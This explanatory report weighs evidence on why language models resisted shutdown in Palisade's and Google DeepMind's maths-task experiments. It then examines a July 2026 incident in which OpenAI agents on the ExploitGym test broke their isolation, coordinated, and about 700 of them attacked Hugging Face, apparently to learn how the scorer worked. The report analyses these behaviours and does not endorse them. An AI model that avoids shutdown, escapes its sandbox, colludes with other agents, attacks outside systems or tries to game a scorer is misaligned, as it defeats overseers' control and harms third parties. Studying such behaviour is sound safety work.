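This problem is central to a dispute about current language models. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message that asking for the next problem would lead to their being shut down. According to Thorstad's account of Palisade's results for thirteen models, the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

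A model might keep running because it values its own survival, because it is trying to finish the maths, or because it interprets the warning as a puzzle it is supposed to solve.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports experiments designed to tell these two explanations apart. The researchers ran several versions of a test similar to Palisade's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times each. They counted the model as compliant only if it asked for the next problem straight away, so trying to submit its answers early counted as a failure. This standard is much stricter than that of Palisade, which counted only successful avoidance of shutdown as a failure.

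| Version of the test | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7 |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84 |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100 |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100 |
| Shutdown only after the maths is finished | 100 |

A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted in the last two versions, where it had either more to lose or nothing left to do, whereas a model that wanted to finish the maths should have complied in both. The model's written reasoning also supported the second explanation. Whenever it failed to comply with the advance instruction, it wrote that it needed to finish its main task or at least save its progress. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

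Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive does, though the researchers did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. The evidence supports this conclusion for the models they tested. But it leaves several doubts:

- The clearer instructions changed two things at once. They gave shutdown priority, and they explained that the way to comply was to keep asking for the next problem. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed. *Why did my model do that?*, a post about investigating models' motives, calls changing the prompt or the environment by far its most effective way to check a hypothesis, but warns that it can be hard to tell what a change really alters.
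- Gemini often suspected a test. In the version with the advance instruction, it wondered in 89 per cent of its failures whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. A model that doubts the threat may not react as it would to a real one.
- No failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.
- The researchers did not test Grok 4, which had been the most resistant model in Palisade's experiments. When Palisade instructed the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. It took an instruction that shutdown had priority over literally any other to bring Grok 4 down to 2 per cent.

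### What the clearer instructions can't settle

A commenter on the post made a more basic objection. A model might understand that staying on helps with almost any task, but give more weight to an explicit instruction. Clear instructions would then stop it from avoiding shutdown without removing the reasoning behind that behaviour. That reasoning might still lead to other unwanted behaviour that nobody had thought to forbid.

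One of the researchers replied by distinguishing narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because being shut down would stop the particular task it has been given. In the general kind, training has made the model try to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The researcher thinks the narrow kind is enough to explain the results. The commenter answered that the narrow kind had always been the concern, because a more capable model would notice that staying on helps with many more tasks.

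The two largely agree about what the models did. The first four versions of the test can't settle their remaining disagreement, because each gives the model unfinished work and so a reason to stay on. The last version removes that reason, and the models complied fully, which is evidence against a strong general drive to stay on. That result is much weaker evidence of what a model would do with a long task and no instruction about shutdown.

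Thorstad adds that none of the tasks involved serious harm, so these results give little evidence about whether a model would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe. He also thinks the results for the models other than Grok 4 could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

Similar problems affect other tests of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* notes the criticisms that researchers find worrying behaviour by searching for it, which leaves its frequency in ordinary use unclear, and that the behaviour often has a harmless explanation. *Model Incrimination* proposes that investigators first list possible causes and then look for evidence that distinguishes them, since confusion can produce the same action as bad intent. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that if a test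 contains conflicting instructions, investigators may learn about the conflict but nothing about the model's motives.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a cyber-security test called ExploitGym. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked, although it would be natural to assume from the attack that they were trying to steal the test's answers.

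The investigators were two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. To compare motives, they looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI model labelled each agent's stated reasons, and an agent could have several:

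| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two reasons, so we can't tell from the labels alone which was the main one. When the AI model had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR thinks these two were often hard to separate, because an agent could want the records of other attempts to learn about scoring.

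The agents' beliefs provide better evidence. Many agents were confident that their task was impossible to solve in the intended way, so they did not expect to find a legitimate solution. They had already found a way to produce the answers the scorer required, but they believed it would check how they had got them, so they did not simply submit them. According to METR, OpenAI used no such check. An observer who assumed that the agents knew this would have found the attack hard to explain, but looking for information about the scorer made sense given what the agents believed.

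Even so, "learning about the scorer" was probably an intermediate goal. It would help an agent whether it wanted to pass its own test or wanted the whole group to pass. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which counts against a purely individual goal, though less strongly because some of them had concluded that they would fail anyway. One OpenAI researcher also pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have joined mainly because others asked them to.

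The percentages are uncertain as well. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that produced them, also ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The labels are also based on what the agents wrote, which may leave out some causes of their behaviour.

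An experiment could separate the motives more clearly. If the agents wanted to know about the scorer in order to pass, convincing them that it checked only the answer should remove most of their interest in Hugging Face. If they had joined to help the others, or because others had asked them to, this information should make less difference as long as the rest of the group was still attacking. The investigators could not run this experiment on the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.
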